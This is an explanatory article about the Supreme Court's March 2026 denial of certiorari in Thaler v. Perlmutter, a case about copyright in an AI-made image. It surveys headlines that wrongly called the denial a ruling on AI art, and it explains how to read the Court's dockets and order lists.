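# Headlines that called the Supreme Court's March 2026 refusal to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter a ruling on AI art

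## The case and the legal terms needed to follow the news about it

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a United States copyright case about a picture that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, says a computer system made on its own. In 2018 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register the picture and named the system as its author. The Office refused because it held that only a human being can be an author, and two federal courts upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Many headlines and posts then reported that the Court had ruled, or confirmed, that AI art cannot be copyrighted.

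Checking such a headline requires some knowledge of legal procedure, which news stories tend to skip. Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter in her official role as Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office, because the office had turned down his copyright application. Nobody in the case was accused of copying anything.

### The application and the refusals

Copyright in the United States arises as soon as an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, without any filing. Registration is a separate step, in which a claimant sends the work to the Copyright Office and receives a certificate if the Office decides that the law allows copyright in it. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's answer to Thaler at the Supreme Court, describes the legal benefits of registration. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue a copier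 in federal court until the Office has either registered the work or refused to. Some money remedies are available only to an owner who registered before the copying began, and in court the certificate counts as initial evidence that the copyright is valid.

Thaler's application, dated 3 November 2018, was for a two-dimensional artwork titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He entered "Creativity Machine" as the author, with the description "Created autonomously by machine". He named himself as the claimant, the person who would own the copyright, and based his claim on "Ownership of the machine". In a note to the Copyright Office, he asked to register the picture as a work made for hire, under the rule that treats an employer as the author of what an employee produces.

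Later accounts disagree about some of these facts, but the application form itself is reproduced in *Appellant's Appendix* (Abbott and Lamoureux, 2024), which was filed with the appeals court. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, certified the form on the day of the application, in 2018. The law firm Sterne Kessler dates the application to 2019, and the appeals court's own opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025) gives 19 May 2019. The error probably arose because the page Judge Millett cites, the second page of the form, lists 19 May 2019 as the "Registration Decision Date". The Copyright Office's Review Board used the 2018 date in its final refusal, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office* quotes at length. The form gives 2012 as the year the picture was completed and 25 May 2016 as the date it was first published, so a writer could fairly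 use either year, depending on the event meant.

The system's name also causes confusion. *The Final Word* (Schneider, 2026), a law-firm post from the day after the denial, and Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI* both call it DABUS, but the copyright application uses only the name "Creativity Machine". Thaler named DABUS as sole inventor in two patent applications, which led to a separate lawsuit, *Thaler v. Vidal*, that the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2023. Readers of a story about Thaler, DABUS and the Supreme Court may therefore need to check which of the two refusals it is about.

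An examiner at the Copyright Office rejected the application on 12 August 2019, writing that the work "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim". The examiner was applying the *human-authorship requirement*, the rule that a work must have a human author to get US copyright. An applicant can ask the Office to reconsider twice, and Thaler did. In the first request, in September 2019, Abbott conceded that the picture lacked traditional human authorship but argued that the requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law. The Office refused again on 30 March 2020. Thaler's second request, of 27 May 2020, went to the three-member Review Board, which refused it on 14 February 2022.

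The Board wrote that it did not need to decide how much human involvement would be enough to earn copyright in a machine-generated work, because Thaler claimed no human contribution.

The Board's decision was the Office's final one, so Thaler could challenge it in court. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs challenges to federal agencies, lets a person ask a federal court to set aside an agency's final decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. Thaler filed such a suit on 2 June 2022 and asked the court to order the Office to withdraw its refusal. Any court reviewing that refusal would have to address copyright law itself, because if the Office is right that a work is not the kind of thing copyright covers, there was never any copyright in it to register.

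### Three levels of court

Federal courts have three levels. Cases normally start in one of the 94 district courts, where a single judge presides and witnesses and a jury may take part, according to a guide from the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana. The loser can appeal to a court of appeals. There, a panel of three judges checks whether the trial court applied the law correctly, without hearing witnesses, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Structure of the Federal Judiciary*.

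U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, lists 12 regional circuits, each with its own court of appeals, and a thirteenth court, the Federal Circuit, which hears particular types of case from the whole country. Thaler lived in Missouri but sued in Washington, D.C., so his appeal went to the court for that region, the D.C. Circuit. The Supreme Court is above all of these courts and mostly chooses its own cases.

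Thaler's case went through all three levels without a trial. In the district court both sides agreed on the key facts and asked for summary judgment, a ruling on the law alone. Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Copyright Office on 18 August 2023. (*Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) gives the date as 3 August, but the opinion is dated 18 August.) Copyright law, she wrote, "protects only works of human creation". By then Thaler was also arguing that he had given the system instructions and directed its work. Howell would not consider this, because a court reviewing an agency's decision has to work from the facts the agency had, and Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously.

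Thaler appealed in October 2023. The D.C. Circuit heard argument on 19 September 2024 and ruled against him on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a unanimous panel, which held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human author. Thaler asked the panel to reconsider and the full court to rehear the case. The court denied both requests on 12 May 2025, and no judge had called for a vote on rehearing by the full court.

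The Supreme Court was the only court left. The Chief Justice gave Thaler extra time, and Abbott filed the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* on the last permitted day, 9 October 2025. The case became No. 25-449. The petition's only question was whether "works outputted by an AI system", if made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", "can be copyrighted".

The government at first chose not to reply. The docket, the running list of filings and orders in a case, is reproduced on SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page. It shows that the Court asked for a response on 26 November and that the government filed its brief on 23 January 2026. In that brief, Sauer and colleagues reworded the question to ask whether the appeals court had correctly upheld the refusal to register an image for which nobody had identified a human author. The difference matters because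 Abbott's "direct, traditional" contribution could leave room for a person who did something less direct, such as setting up or prompting the system, while the government's version deals with one application in which no human author appeared.

The petition was on the list for the justices' conference of 27 February 2026. The entry for 2 March reads, in full, "Petition DENIED."

### The terms

*Certiorari* (often "cert" in news stories) is the order by which the Supreme Court agrees to review a lower court's decision. A party asks for it by petition, as Thaler did. A *denial of certiorari* is the Court's refusal to review the case, and it leaves the lower court's judgment in place. The Court denies most petitions. According to U.S. Courts, the justices hear about 100 to 150 cases a year out of more than 7,000 requests.

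The *merits* are the legal question the parties are fighting over, as distinct from whether a court will hear the case. Here the question was whether a work with no human author can have copyright. Howell and the D.C. Circuit both decided it. On 27 February, the Supreme Court had before it a request to take up that question.

In law, to *affirm* is to uphold a lower court's judgment after taking the case. The D.C. Circuit affirmed Howell's judgment after receiving briefs on the merits and hearing argument, and it published an opinion explaining its reasons. A denial of review is not an affirmance, but the two are easy to confuse because the practical result for the losing party can be the same, as it was for Thaler, who would have been left without a registration either way.

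A court's *holding* is the part of its decision that was necessary to decide the case. Opinions usually also contain background, asides and remarks about possible future cases. Later courts may have to follow the holding, but they don't have to follow the rest, such as the passage in Millett's opinion on whether the android Data from *Star Trek* writes better poetry than ChatGPT.

*Binding precedent* is an earlier holding that a court must follow, even if its judges disagree with it. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the federal courts, once an appeals court panel publishes an opinion on an issue, no later panel of the same court can overrule it, though the circuit's judges can reconsider the issue in a larger sitting called *en banc*. Thaler asked for an en banc sitting in May 2025.

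*Persuasive authority* is a decision that a court may find convincing but is free to reject. For example, in her opinion Millett supported the human-authorship requirement by citing a 2011 decision of the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court based in Chicago, which had refused copyright in a planted garden and said that authors must be human. The D.C. Circuit did not have to follow that decision, but cited it because it thought the decision was right.

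An *AI-only work* is one for which nobody claims any human creative contribution. "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", as Thaler described it to the Copyright Office, is an example. An *AI-assisted work* is one made with AI to which a person claims to have contributed creative expression. An illustrator who generates a background and paints the figures by hand would have an AI-assisted work. So would someone who says that fifty rounds of prompting and selection made an image theirs. The label depends on what the person claims, not on whether the claim succeeds.

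### The sentence to test

Most of the headlines said something like "The Supreme Court ruled that AI art cannot be copyrighted." This sentence makes two claims that need to be checked separately.

One claim is that the Supreme Court *ruled*, which in ordinary use means that the justices considered whether a machine's picture can have copyright and answered no. Words such as "affirmed", "upheld" and "confirmed" imply the same thing. Readers can check this claim against the Court's own record of what it did on 2 March 2026.

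The other is that the rule, whichever court it came from, covers *AI art* in general. Most people will take that phrase to mean any picture made with an image generator, including their own. Thaler's application was for an AI-only work, and whether the decision against him also covers AI-assisted works depends on the text of the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

Whether the Supreme Court ruled and whether the decision covered all AI art are separate questions. The Court could have taken the case and ruled only on works made entirely by AI, or it could have declined to hear the case after the appeals court set a rule for everything an image generator produces. Correcting only the word "ruled" can therefore leave readers with the wrong idea about which pictures copyright protects.

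## How the refusal was reported in March 2026 and afterwards

Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026) correctly reported the refusal on 2 March, the day it happened, and several outlets cited Reuters in their own stories. At least one of those stories nevertheless described the refusal as a decision about AI art, as did some stories that drew on other sources.

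The published wordings fall into four groups. Some writers accurately reported that the Court had declined to hear the case. Others wrote that it had ruled, others that it had confirmed or affirmed an existing rule, and some used headlines that could be read either as a refusal or as a ruling. The examples are not a systematic sample, so they show which mistakes people made but not how common each one was. A few come from marketing copy, small blogs and news aggregators, which are useful as examples of wording but not as sources on the case.

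### Reports that the Court declined the case

Blake Brittain began his Reuters report by saying that the Court had declined "to take up the issue" of whether AI-generated art can be copyrighted. He attributed each statement about the law to its source. He credited the phrase "bedrock requirement of copyright" to the federal judge who ruled in 2023, and the argument that "author" means a human being to the Trump administration, which had urged the Court not to hear the case. He also distinguished Thaler from artists who had sought copyright in images they made with the image generator Midjourney and argued that they had created the images with AI assistance.

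Brittain was less reliable on the history. He called the system DABUS and dated the Copyright Office's rejection to 2022, the year of its final refusal rather than its first.

Courthouse News Service published "Supreme Court denies appeal in AI-generated art case" on the same day. That evening BumRushDaShow (2026) posted the article's opening paragraphs on the forum Democratic Underground, including the statement that the decision "leaves standing" the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Shortly after midnight another user replied that the justices "didn't actually affirm it" but had let it stand. Several professional writers missed this distinction. Courthouse News also got the name of Thaler's system slightly wrong, calling it the "Creative Machine".

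Larger and more specialised outlets also had accurate headlines, including CNET's *Supreme Court Declines Case on Granting Copyright to AI-Created Art* and *Supreme Court Denies Petition In AI Art Copyright Case* (2026), from the legal newswire Mealey's on 3 March. An Epoch Times story from the same day, *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (Vadum, 2026), added that the order was unsigned and that the Court had not explained it. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rejects appeal from computer scientist seeking copyright for AI-created artwork* is a little looser, since courts also reject appeals after hearing them, but the article explains that the decision leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place.

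The photography site PetaPixel followed on 4 March with *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case*. The headline and the account of what the Court did are correct, but the article gets the timing of one quotation wrong. Thaler's lawyers had warned that "even if it later overturns the Copyright Office's test in another case", the Court would be too late to prevent the damage. PetaPixel presented this as something they said after the refusal, whereas Reuters took it from an earlier filing to the Court. The warning makes sense only if the Court could turn Thaler away and still decide the question differently later, which his own lawyers evidently thought it could.

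### Reports that the Court ruled

*U.S. Supreme Court rules AI cannot hold Copyrights* (2026), published on 3 March by the art magazine ArtDependence, is wrong in its text as well as its headline. It begins by repeating that the Court "has ruled" and later says that the Court "upheld the Copyright Office's decision". It also lists two reasons for the decision, although the Court gave none. The first, that human authorship is "a foundational requirement of copyright law", closely resembles the district judge's "bedrock requirement". The second, that "author" means humans, not machines, matches the argument that Reuters had attributed to the administration. ArtDependence seems to have taken the words of a lower-court judge and of one side's lawyers and credited both to the Supreme Court.

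The headline also misstates who was supposed to own the copyright. According to ArtDependence, Thaler wanted to register the AI as the copyright holder, but his application named himself as the owner. The same mistake appears in several other articles about the case, including some that describe the Supreme Court's action correctly.

*The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art* (2026), also published on 3 March by the filmmaking site No Film School, describes the Court's action inconsistently. It attributes the answer "not if a human didn't make it" to "the highest court in the United States", then states a few lines later that the Court "officially declined to hear" the case. It goes on to call the D.C. Circuit's ruling "the law of the land", which overstates how many courts have to follow it, and ends by calling the whole affair "a landmark ruling".

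No Film School's article credited all of this information to The Verge, a technology news site. The Verge had reported that the Court declined the case, so No Film School introduced the "ruling" when it retold the story. The article is more accurate about AI art in general than its headline. Its subheading is "AI cannot be copyrighted", but the text discusses how a filmmaker who directs the composition and lighting of an AI-assisted shot might still have a claim.

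Some writers outside the English-language press made the same error. On 9 March 2026, the German advertising magazine W&V published *Warum KI niemals träumt* ("Why AI never dreams"), an essay labelled "US Supreme Court Urteil" ("US Supreme Court judgment"). Its introduction says the Supreme Court itself denied copyright to machine-made images.

Using the correct legal term does not guarantee accurate reporting either. *AI-Created Works Have No Copyright* (2026), a blog post by logdew whose full title offers an explanation of the "Supreme Court's Final Ruling", correctly gives the case number and reports in its first sentence that the Court denied certiorari. The next sentence states that the American judiciary has delivered "its final answer" on whether AI works can have copyright. The author evidently knew the right term but either did not know or did not consider what it meant.

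### Reports that the Court confirmed or affirmed a rule

Words such as "confirmed" and "affirmed" are easier to defend than "ruled", because the refusal left the lower court's judgment in force, but they still wrongly imply that the justices agreed with it.

The most widely seen example is probably a post on X by the account ToonHive, which Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, quoted in full on his blog, TechnoLlama. ToonHive first wrote that AI-generated artwork was "officially" ineligible for copyright because the Court had declined to review an appeal. The post's second sentence begins "The court rules that artwork needs to have a human creator", so it belongs with the "ruled" headlines too. When Guadamuz wrote, the post had 10.5 million views and more than 215,000 likes. His article is undated, but its first comments are from 6 March, so the post had probably reached those figures within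 about four days of the refusal. Views don't show that anyone read or believed the post. The likes are better evidence that people took it in, but they don't show which sentence people were responding to.

*Why AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted, According to the Supreme Court*, an undated article by de Boer on the product-review site Gadget Review, said the Court "made that official by refusing to hear" the case. This correctly reports the refusal but misstates its meaning. De Boer also attributed a sentence about "the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim" to every body that considered the case, including the D.C. Circuit, but the sentence comes from the Copyright Office's refusal letter. De Boer wrote that the outputs of image generators such as DALL-E enter the public domain immediately, but added that the courts had left room for works over which people keep real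 creative control.

Large outlets made the mistake as well. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* opens by saying that the Court affirmed the Copyright Office's stance, "As reported Monday by Reuters", but Reuters had not reported that. A reader who trusted the attribution would have thought the error came from Reuters. The article's full headline is accurate. It reports that the Court declined to hear the case, and the word "still" makes clear that nothing had changed.

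TechSpot, another technology site, ran an article by Maruccia headlined *The US Supreme Court is not interested in enforcing copyright for AI-generated images*. The headline suggests that a copyright existed and that the Court would not enforce it, whereas Thaler's complaint was that the Copyright Office would not register one. Maruccia wrote that the Court was "implicitly reaffirming" a principle and then that it was "upholding" a decision of the USPTO, the patent office, which had no part in this case. The mix-up probably comes from Thaler's earlier patent case.

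The wording lasted well beyond the first week. On 8 April the newsletter Pro Photo Daily published Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, whose full headline describes the Court as having "Buried An Easy AI Case". Schonauer correctly reported that the Court had declined the appeal, then wrote that "the decision by SCOTUS upheld lower court rulings". (SCOTUS is a common abbreviation for the Supreme Court of the United States.)

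On 19 June, four local American newspapers published a piece of marketing content, Webber (2026), *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*. The rest of the headline described this as good news for marketers. The Star-Herald in Scottsbluff, Nebraska, the Omaha World-Herald, the Montana Standard and the Ravalli Republic all credited the article as "provided content" and filed it under "exclusive". A reader who saw the headline on all four websites could reasonably have thought that four newsrooms agreed, when it was one article by one author. The article's summary is more accurate than its headline. It says the Court "declined to hear" the case and limits the consequence to "purely AI-generated images".

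*Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026), published by the website Auton AI News on 20 October, reports the refusal accurately in both its headline and the article itself. But the page's description, the kind of text that search engines often show under a link, falsely says that the "US Copyright Office and Supreme Court" affirmed that only human-created content can have copyright.

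Six days later the same site included the story in a weekly news roundup, although the refusal was almost eight months old. Auton AI News' *AI Copyright Ruling Bars AI Systems From Holding Claims* (2026) describes the refusal in three ways. The main headline refers to a "Supreme Court AI Copyright Ruling". According to the description, the Court upheld an "AI copyright ban", and according to the first key point, it let a ruling stand. Only the last is correct. A reader that week could also have thought that the Supreme Court had just acted.

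### Headlines that can be read either way

The Verge's story circulated under two headlines. One was The Verge's *Supreme Court won't hear AI-generated art copyright case*, which is accurate. The other contained the words "can't be copyrighted after Supreme Court declines", which is true if "after" only gives the order of events. But many readers will take "after" to mean "because", as if AI art could have been copyrighted until the Court declined the case. The Copyright Office had been refusing Thaler registration since 2019.

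Punctuation can make the same words read more like a ruling. The headline on downthetubes, a comics news site, begins *AI-generated art can't be copyrighted*, followed by a colon and a statement that the Court "declines to review the rule". Headline writers often use a colon to introduce the person who said something, so a hurried reader could attribute the opening words to the Court. The article itself explains that by refusing the case, the Court "leaves that standard untouched".

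Bomboy's article of 11 March for the National Constitution Center, a museum and educational organisation, is headed "Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright". "Denies" is the correct legal verb, but the Court denied a petition asking it to hear the case, and denying a *claim* normally means deciding that it fails. For most of the article Bomboy kept the two apart, writing that the Court acted "without comment" and explaining how limited the appeals court's decision was. But in his last sentence about the case, he wrote that the Supreme Court "agreed with" the government's lawyer and the appeals court by turning Thaler away. This is an error, because refusing to hear a case does not mean agreeing with the lower court's decision.

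The German technology site heise used another legal verb loosely. In *Copyright dispute over AI-generated art*, Knobloch reported in the headline that the Court "dismisses case" and in the text that it had dismissed Thaler's lawsuit, but also that it had refused to address the copyright question. A court can dismiss only a lawsuit that is before it, and the Supreme Court had declined to take this one.

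Two headlines are hard to judge as statements about the Court because they focus on the consequences of its refusal. They are *The Supreme Court Just Dealt a Crushing Blow to “AI Artists”* (Tangermann), on the website Futurism, and *Forget About Getting Your AI Art Copyrighted* (Nayyar, 2026), which the art magazine Hyperallergic published on 6 March. Both pages correctly report that the Court declined to hear the case, but their headlines are broader than the case was. "AI artists" and "your AI art" include people who prompt an image generator, choose among the results and rework them, and Thaler had told the Copyright Office that his picture involved no such person. Futurism also placed a quotation about the meaning of "author" directly under its headline without naming the speaker. The quotation comes from the administration's brief, but its position makes it look like part of a judgment.

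*Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?* (Greenberg and Ganir, 2026), published on the law blog The TMCA on 4 June, answered its own question with "The Supreme Court Just Declined to Say Yes". That wording is literally true but one-sided, because the Court also declined to say no.

### Corrections and legal commentary

Guadamuz wrote his TechnoLlama article, whose title begins "No, the US Supreme Court did not declare", to correct the headlines. He did not name most of the outlets, though he thought some of them should have known better, and he singled out the ToonHive post as perhaps the worst case. He allowed that the story had "a small kernel of truth", but his main point was that most of the reporting was inaccurate because the Court's action amounted to one line in the docket. "Most" was his impression from reading the coverage, not a count, and the accurate stories from Reuters, CNET and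 others are some reason for caution about it.

He then corrected the other half of the headline, explaining that the courts in this case never decided how much human involvement would be enough for copyright. He doubted that any of his own AI-generated llama pictures would qualify for protection.

Other corrections addressed only one of the two mistakes. *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, from the AI news site The Decoder, explains well which works the case covered, including that it leaves open whether someone who uses AI as a creative tool can claim copyright in the result. Its first sentence reports that the Court refused to take the case, but the next calls the refusal "the ruling", which "only covers one extreme scenario", and the word returns several times. In places it could refer to the lower courts' decisions, but the article does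 not make that clear. Although the Supreme Court issued no ruling, readers could finish the article believing it had issued a narrow one.

A story about this case can use the word "ruling" correctly. Paige (2026), in *Supreme Court Won't Hear AI Copyright Case*, a post for authors dated 3 March, states that "the ruling in Thaler v. Perlmutter stands", which is correct if the ruling is the D.C. Circuit's. The first part of Paige's headline is also accurate, but the rest, "Confirming That Fully AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted", is a misreading, although "Fully" correctly limits the claim to the kind of work at issue in the case.

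Lawyers and law students were generally more careful about the event, but some gave it more meaning than it had. Nelson (2026) made the strongest claim in *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, a post for a Syracuse University law journal. Nelson wrote that the Court's silence "effectively affirms" the lower court, and that the refusal "makes clear" that AI-generated works cannot have copyright because authorship requires a human mind. But the Court gave no reasons, so its refusal can't make that reason clear. "Effectively" may be fair as a description of Thaler's own position, but readers are likely to apply it to the legal question as well.

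"Cements" and its variants have the same problem. No Film School used "effectively cemented" and Gadget Review used "cementing". The aggregator Particle.news had one of the most exact headlines, *Supreme Court Leaves In Place Rulings That AI-Only Art Lacks Copyright* (2026), which names both the Court's action and the kind of work concerned. Yet the text beneath it began "The denial cements". Law firms chose milder verbs. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI, art and global approaches to copyright law* (2026) uses "reinforces" to describe the refusal's effect on the human-authorship requirement, and Wallis (2026), writing for Munck Wilson, used "underlines". Those verbs suit the practical situation, since the Copyright Office still applies the requirement and faces one fewer challenge to it. They are less suitable if readers take them to mean that the Supreme Court now supports the requirement.

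Wallis also wrote that the denial "effectively closes the book, at least for now". Schneider made the same important qualification and put a question mark after "The Final Word" in his title. On 6 March, Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) likewise told clients that the Court might still take up the question. Five days later, Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) gave the most precise short description, saying that the denial of certiorari left the D.C. Circuit's opinion "standing, and unaddressed by the Supreme Court".

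## How to find out what the Supreme Court did in a case

The Supreme Court publishes its records for free on its website, so a reader can check a headline about *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in a few minutes. The relevant documents are the case's docket and the *order list*, in which the Court announces denials and other short orders in many cases at once, usually without giving reasons.

### Finding the docket

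The website's docket search takes either a party's name or a case number. The number is safer because Shira Perlmutter was also in a Supreme Court dispute about her own job, *Blanche v. Perlmutter*, and a search for her name can lead to that case instead. Thaler's case is No. 25-449, where 25 stands for the term that began in October 2025 and 449 is the petition's place in that term's sequence. *Justices Delay Copyright Chief Case Until FTC Firing Decision* (Moreno, 2025) lists *Blanche v. Perlmutter* as 25A478. The "A" marks an application, which asks for a quick and usually temporary order, rather than a petition for certiorari.

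Each docket page opens with a box of basic facts. In the Supreme Court's *Docket for 25-1391* (2026), the page for a music copyright case called *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, the box names the parties and the lower court and gives a "Decision Date" of 12 January 2026. This is the date on which the appeals court ruled, though it could be mistaken for the date of a Supreme Court decision. The Supreme Court did not act until 19 October. For Thaler, the equivalent date is 18 March 2025, and a list of new petitions from SMU (2025), a university in Texas, also gives the appeals court's number for his case, 23-5233. Readers can use these details to check that they have the right docket.

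### Reading the entries

The entries run from oldest to newest, and most filings on the Court's site link to the document. Thaler's docket begins in July 2025 with a request for more time, which has its own number, 25A82. Many of the later entries are routine. Two groups of outsiders filed briefs, one led by the law professor Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and the other by Phyllis Schlafly Eagles, a conservative organisation.

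On 25 November the Court's staff listed the petition for the justices' conference of 12 December, the private meeting at which they vote on petitions. A day later the Court asked the government to respond, which pushed the vote back to February. Since the Court does not usually grant a petition before the other side has had a chance to answer it, the request probably means that at least one justice wanted to know more about the case, but it doesn't mean that any of them favoured Thaler.

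The docket entry for 2 March, "Petition DENIED," shows that the Court refused to hear the case. If it had agreed, the docket would show the petition granted, followed by months of further briefs, an argument and a judgment. The Supreme Court's *Journal* (2025), the official minutes of its sittings, records a judgment two days later in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, an immigration case. That entry reads "Judgment affirmed. Opinion by Justice Jackson," and there is no similar entry for Thaler.

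Other websites copy the Court's records, and some introduce mistakes. Supreme Court Case Tracker's page *Johnson v. High Desert State Prison* lists the case as "Decided", with a "Decision released" on 2 March 2026, and suggests starting with "the holding". But the Court denied certiorari in *Johnson* on the same day as in *Thaler*, so the case has no Supreme Court holding.

### Finding the line in the order list

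The Supreme Court's *Orders of the Court* (2026) page says that the Court disposes of the "vast majority" of its cases by unsigned orders, such as a denial of certiorari without comment. The Court publishes a regular order list on each Monday that it sits, and 2 March was a Monday. The website files these lists by term, and the page for 2026 starts on 5 October 2026, so the lists for March 2026 are under 2025.

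The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 9 March follows the standard format. Capitalised headings separate pending cases, petitions granted and petitions denied, and each line starts with the case number, followed by the first party's surname. Searching the file for "25-449" is the quickest way to find Thaler. The words denying the petition may be well below the case name, because the Court usually prints a long column of cases under "Certiorari Denied" and then denies them all in a single sentence. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) correctly described the document that day as "an order list including the denial".

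The Supreme Court's *Journal* gives each case its own sentence, which makes it easier to read. Thaler's entry is on pages 402 and 403, between a petition from the Public Interest Legal Foundation and one from a California water district. The entry lists the case number, the parties and the appeals court, and ends with the word "denied".

Page 403 lists another copyright case, *Woodland v. Hill*, in which a model had accused the rapper Lil Nas X of copying his photographs. The sentence denying review is the same as Thaler's except for the names and the appeals court. Neither sentence mentions what the case was about, so neither can be read as a ruling on AI art or photographs.

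The Court warns that its electronic orders may contain errors and that the later printed version takes precedence. In Thaler's case, the docket and the *Journal* match.

### What is missing from the record

SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, lists "N/A" for the argument, opinion, vote and author in the summary table above its copy of Thaler's docket. The *Journal* entry mentions no dissent or recusal.

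These gaps are informative because the Court prints such details when there are any. In *Johnson*, the *Journal* records that Justice Kagan would have granted the petition and that Justice Sotomayor wrote a dissent, which Justice Jackson joined. In another denial that day, *Maryland v. 3M*, it records that Justice Alito took no part.

A justice who disagrees with a denial doesn't have to say so publicly. Vadum wrote in his Epoch Times story that "No justices dissented", but the record shows only that no justice *noted* a dissent. Granting a petition takes four votes, so as many as three justices could have voted to hear Thaler's case without the public knowing.

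The Court also gave no guidance to the people who had asked for it. IPWatchdog reports that people on both sides of the debate over AI authorship had invited the Court to clarify the law. It quotes the brief in which Phyllis Schlafly Eagles told the justices, "Continued silence by the Court on this issue is no longer helpful."

### Rehearing and the late brief

After a denial, the losing party has 25 days to ask the Court to reconsider. Thaler's deadline was 27 March 2026, and SCOTUSblog's copy of the docket showed no such request as of 16 April. On 6 April the Court denied five requests for rehearing, including one from May Chen, whose petition it had denied on the same day as Thaler's. None of the five came from Thaler.

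The docket's only entry after the denial, dated 8 March, six days later, reads "Amicus brief of Lea Bishop submitted." An *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court, is someone outside the case who offers the judges information or arguments. Bishop, a law professor, had already tried to file a brief in support of neither party, but the docket lists it as "not accepted for filing" (Bishop, 2026, *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae*). The later document (Bishop, 2026, *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Professor Lea Bishop*) asks for permission to file after the deadline.

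The motion's file name is dated 28 February, so Bishop may have prepared it before the denial, but the justices had already held their conference on 27 February. The docket shows no action by the Court on the motion, and submitting a brief does not reopen a case. A reader could easily conclude that the case was still going from the website of the Artificial Inventor Project, which runs Thaler's test cases, because it mentions the motion directly after the denial.

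### Five things a headline may be describing

News stories call several Supreme Court actions, including denials, decisions or rulings. These actions differ in what they settle and whether they create binding precedent.

| Action | What it decides | Does it set precedent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion after argument | The legal question that the Court agreed to hear | Yes, for all US courts on questions of federal law | *Cox v. Sony* (2026), on an internet provider's liability for its customers' copyright infringement |
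| Summary affirmance | That the lower court reached the right result, without a full hearing | Yes, but only on the points necessary to that result | No copyright example from 2026; most cases concern elections |
| Affirmance by an equally divided Court | Who wins this case | No | *BMG v. Vetter* (October 2026), which had the same effect because too few justices could take part |
| Order on an emergency application | What happens while the case continues | Not a final answer on the law, but lower courts should take it into account in similar cases | *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (June 2026) |
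| Denial of certiorari | That the Court will not review the case | No | *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2026) |

*Cox* affected other cases within weeks. On 6 April, according to the *Journal*, the Court cancelled an appeals court's judgment in a similar dispute between record companies and another internet provider, Grande Communications, and told the appeals court to reconsider the case "in light of" *Cox*. The denial in *Thaler* gave lower courts no comparable ruling to apply.

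The Court sometimes decides a legal question without hearing argument. On 26 January, for example, it granted a petition in *Klein v. Martin* and reversed the lower court in the same order, with an unsigned opinion. The words to look for are "granted" together with "reversed", "vacated" or "affirmed".

### How a judgment can be affirmed without setting precedent

A court's *judgment* is the outcome of a case, such as an order that one side pay the other. Precedent comes from the legal reasons that a majority of the judges adopt to reach that outcome. If the justices split four to four, the Court affirms the lower court's judgment, which leaves it in place, but sets no precedent because no legal reasoning has a majority.

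In *Costco v. Omega*, a 2010 copyright case, the Court considered whether a shop needed the copyright owner's permission to resell goods made and first sold abroad, in this case watches with a copyrighted design on the back. The justices divided four to four, which left Omega's win in the appeals court in place but didn't settle the question for anyone else. Three years later, in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons*, the Court took up the same legal question and a majority decided it the other way.

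*Vetter* reached the same position for a different reason. Cyril Vetter co-wrote the song "Double Shot (Of My Baby's Love)" in 1962. US law lets songwriters take back rights they signed away decades earlier, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court based in New Orleans, held that he could recover his rights worldwide. Music publishers asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, but four justices (Sotomayor, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson) took no part. That left five, and federal law requires six for the Court to act.

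A statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2109, covers this situation. If the remaining justices believe that the Court will not be able to hear the case in its next term either, they must affirm the lower court's judgment. The order of 19 October, which appears in full on the Supreme Court's docket, therefore states that "the judgment is affirmed" and quotes the statute, under which this has "the same effect as upon affirmance by an equally divided court".

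The order does not explain why the four justices stepped aside. Hicks (2026), in *Supreme Court Can’t Take up Copyright Case*, points out that all four have book deals with Penguin Random House, whose parent company also owns the music publisher BMG. Johnson (2026), in *Supreme Court recusals stop music case in its tracks, strike warning note*, notes that the justices largely police their own conflicts of interest.

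The law professor Vladeck wrote in *Bonus 258* (2026) that the order "has the same practical effect as a denial of certiorari". That seems right for the publishers, who lost either way, and for other songwriters, who still have no nationwide ruling. Law360's *Copyright Ruling Leaves Worldwide Rights In Legal Limbo* warned that the music business now faces "potentially different rules".

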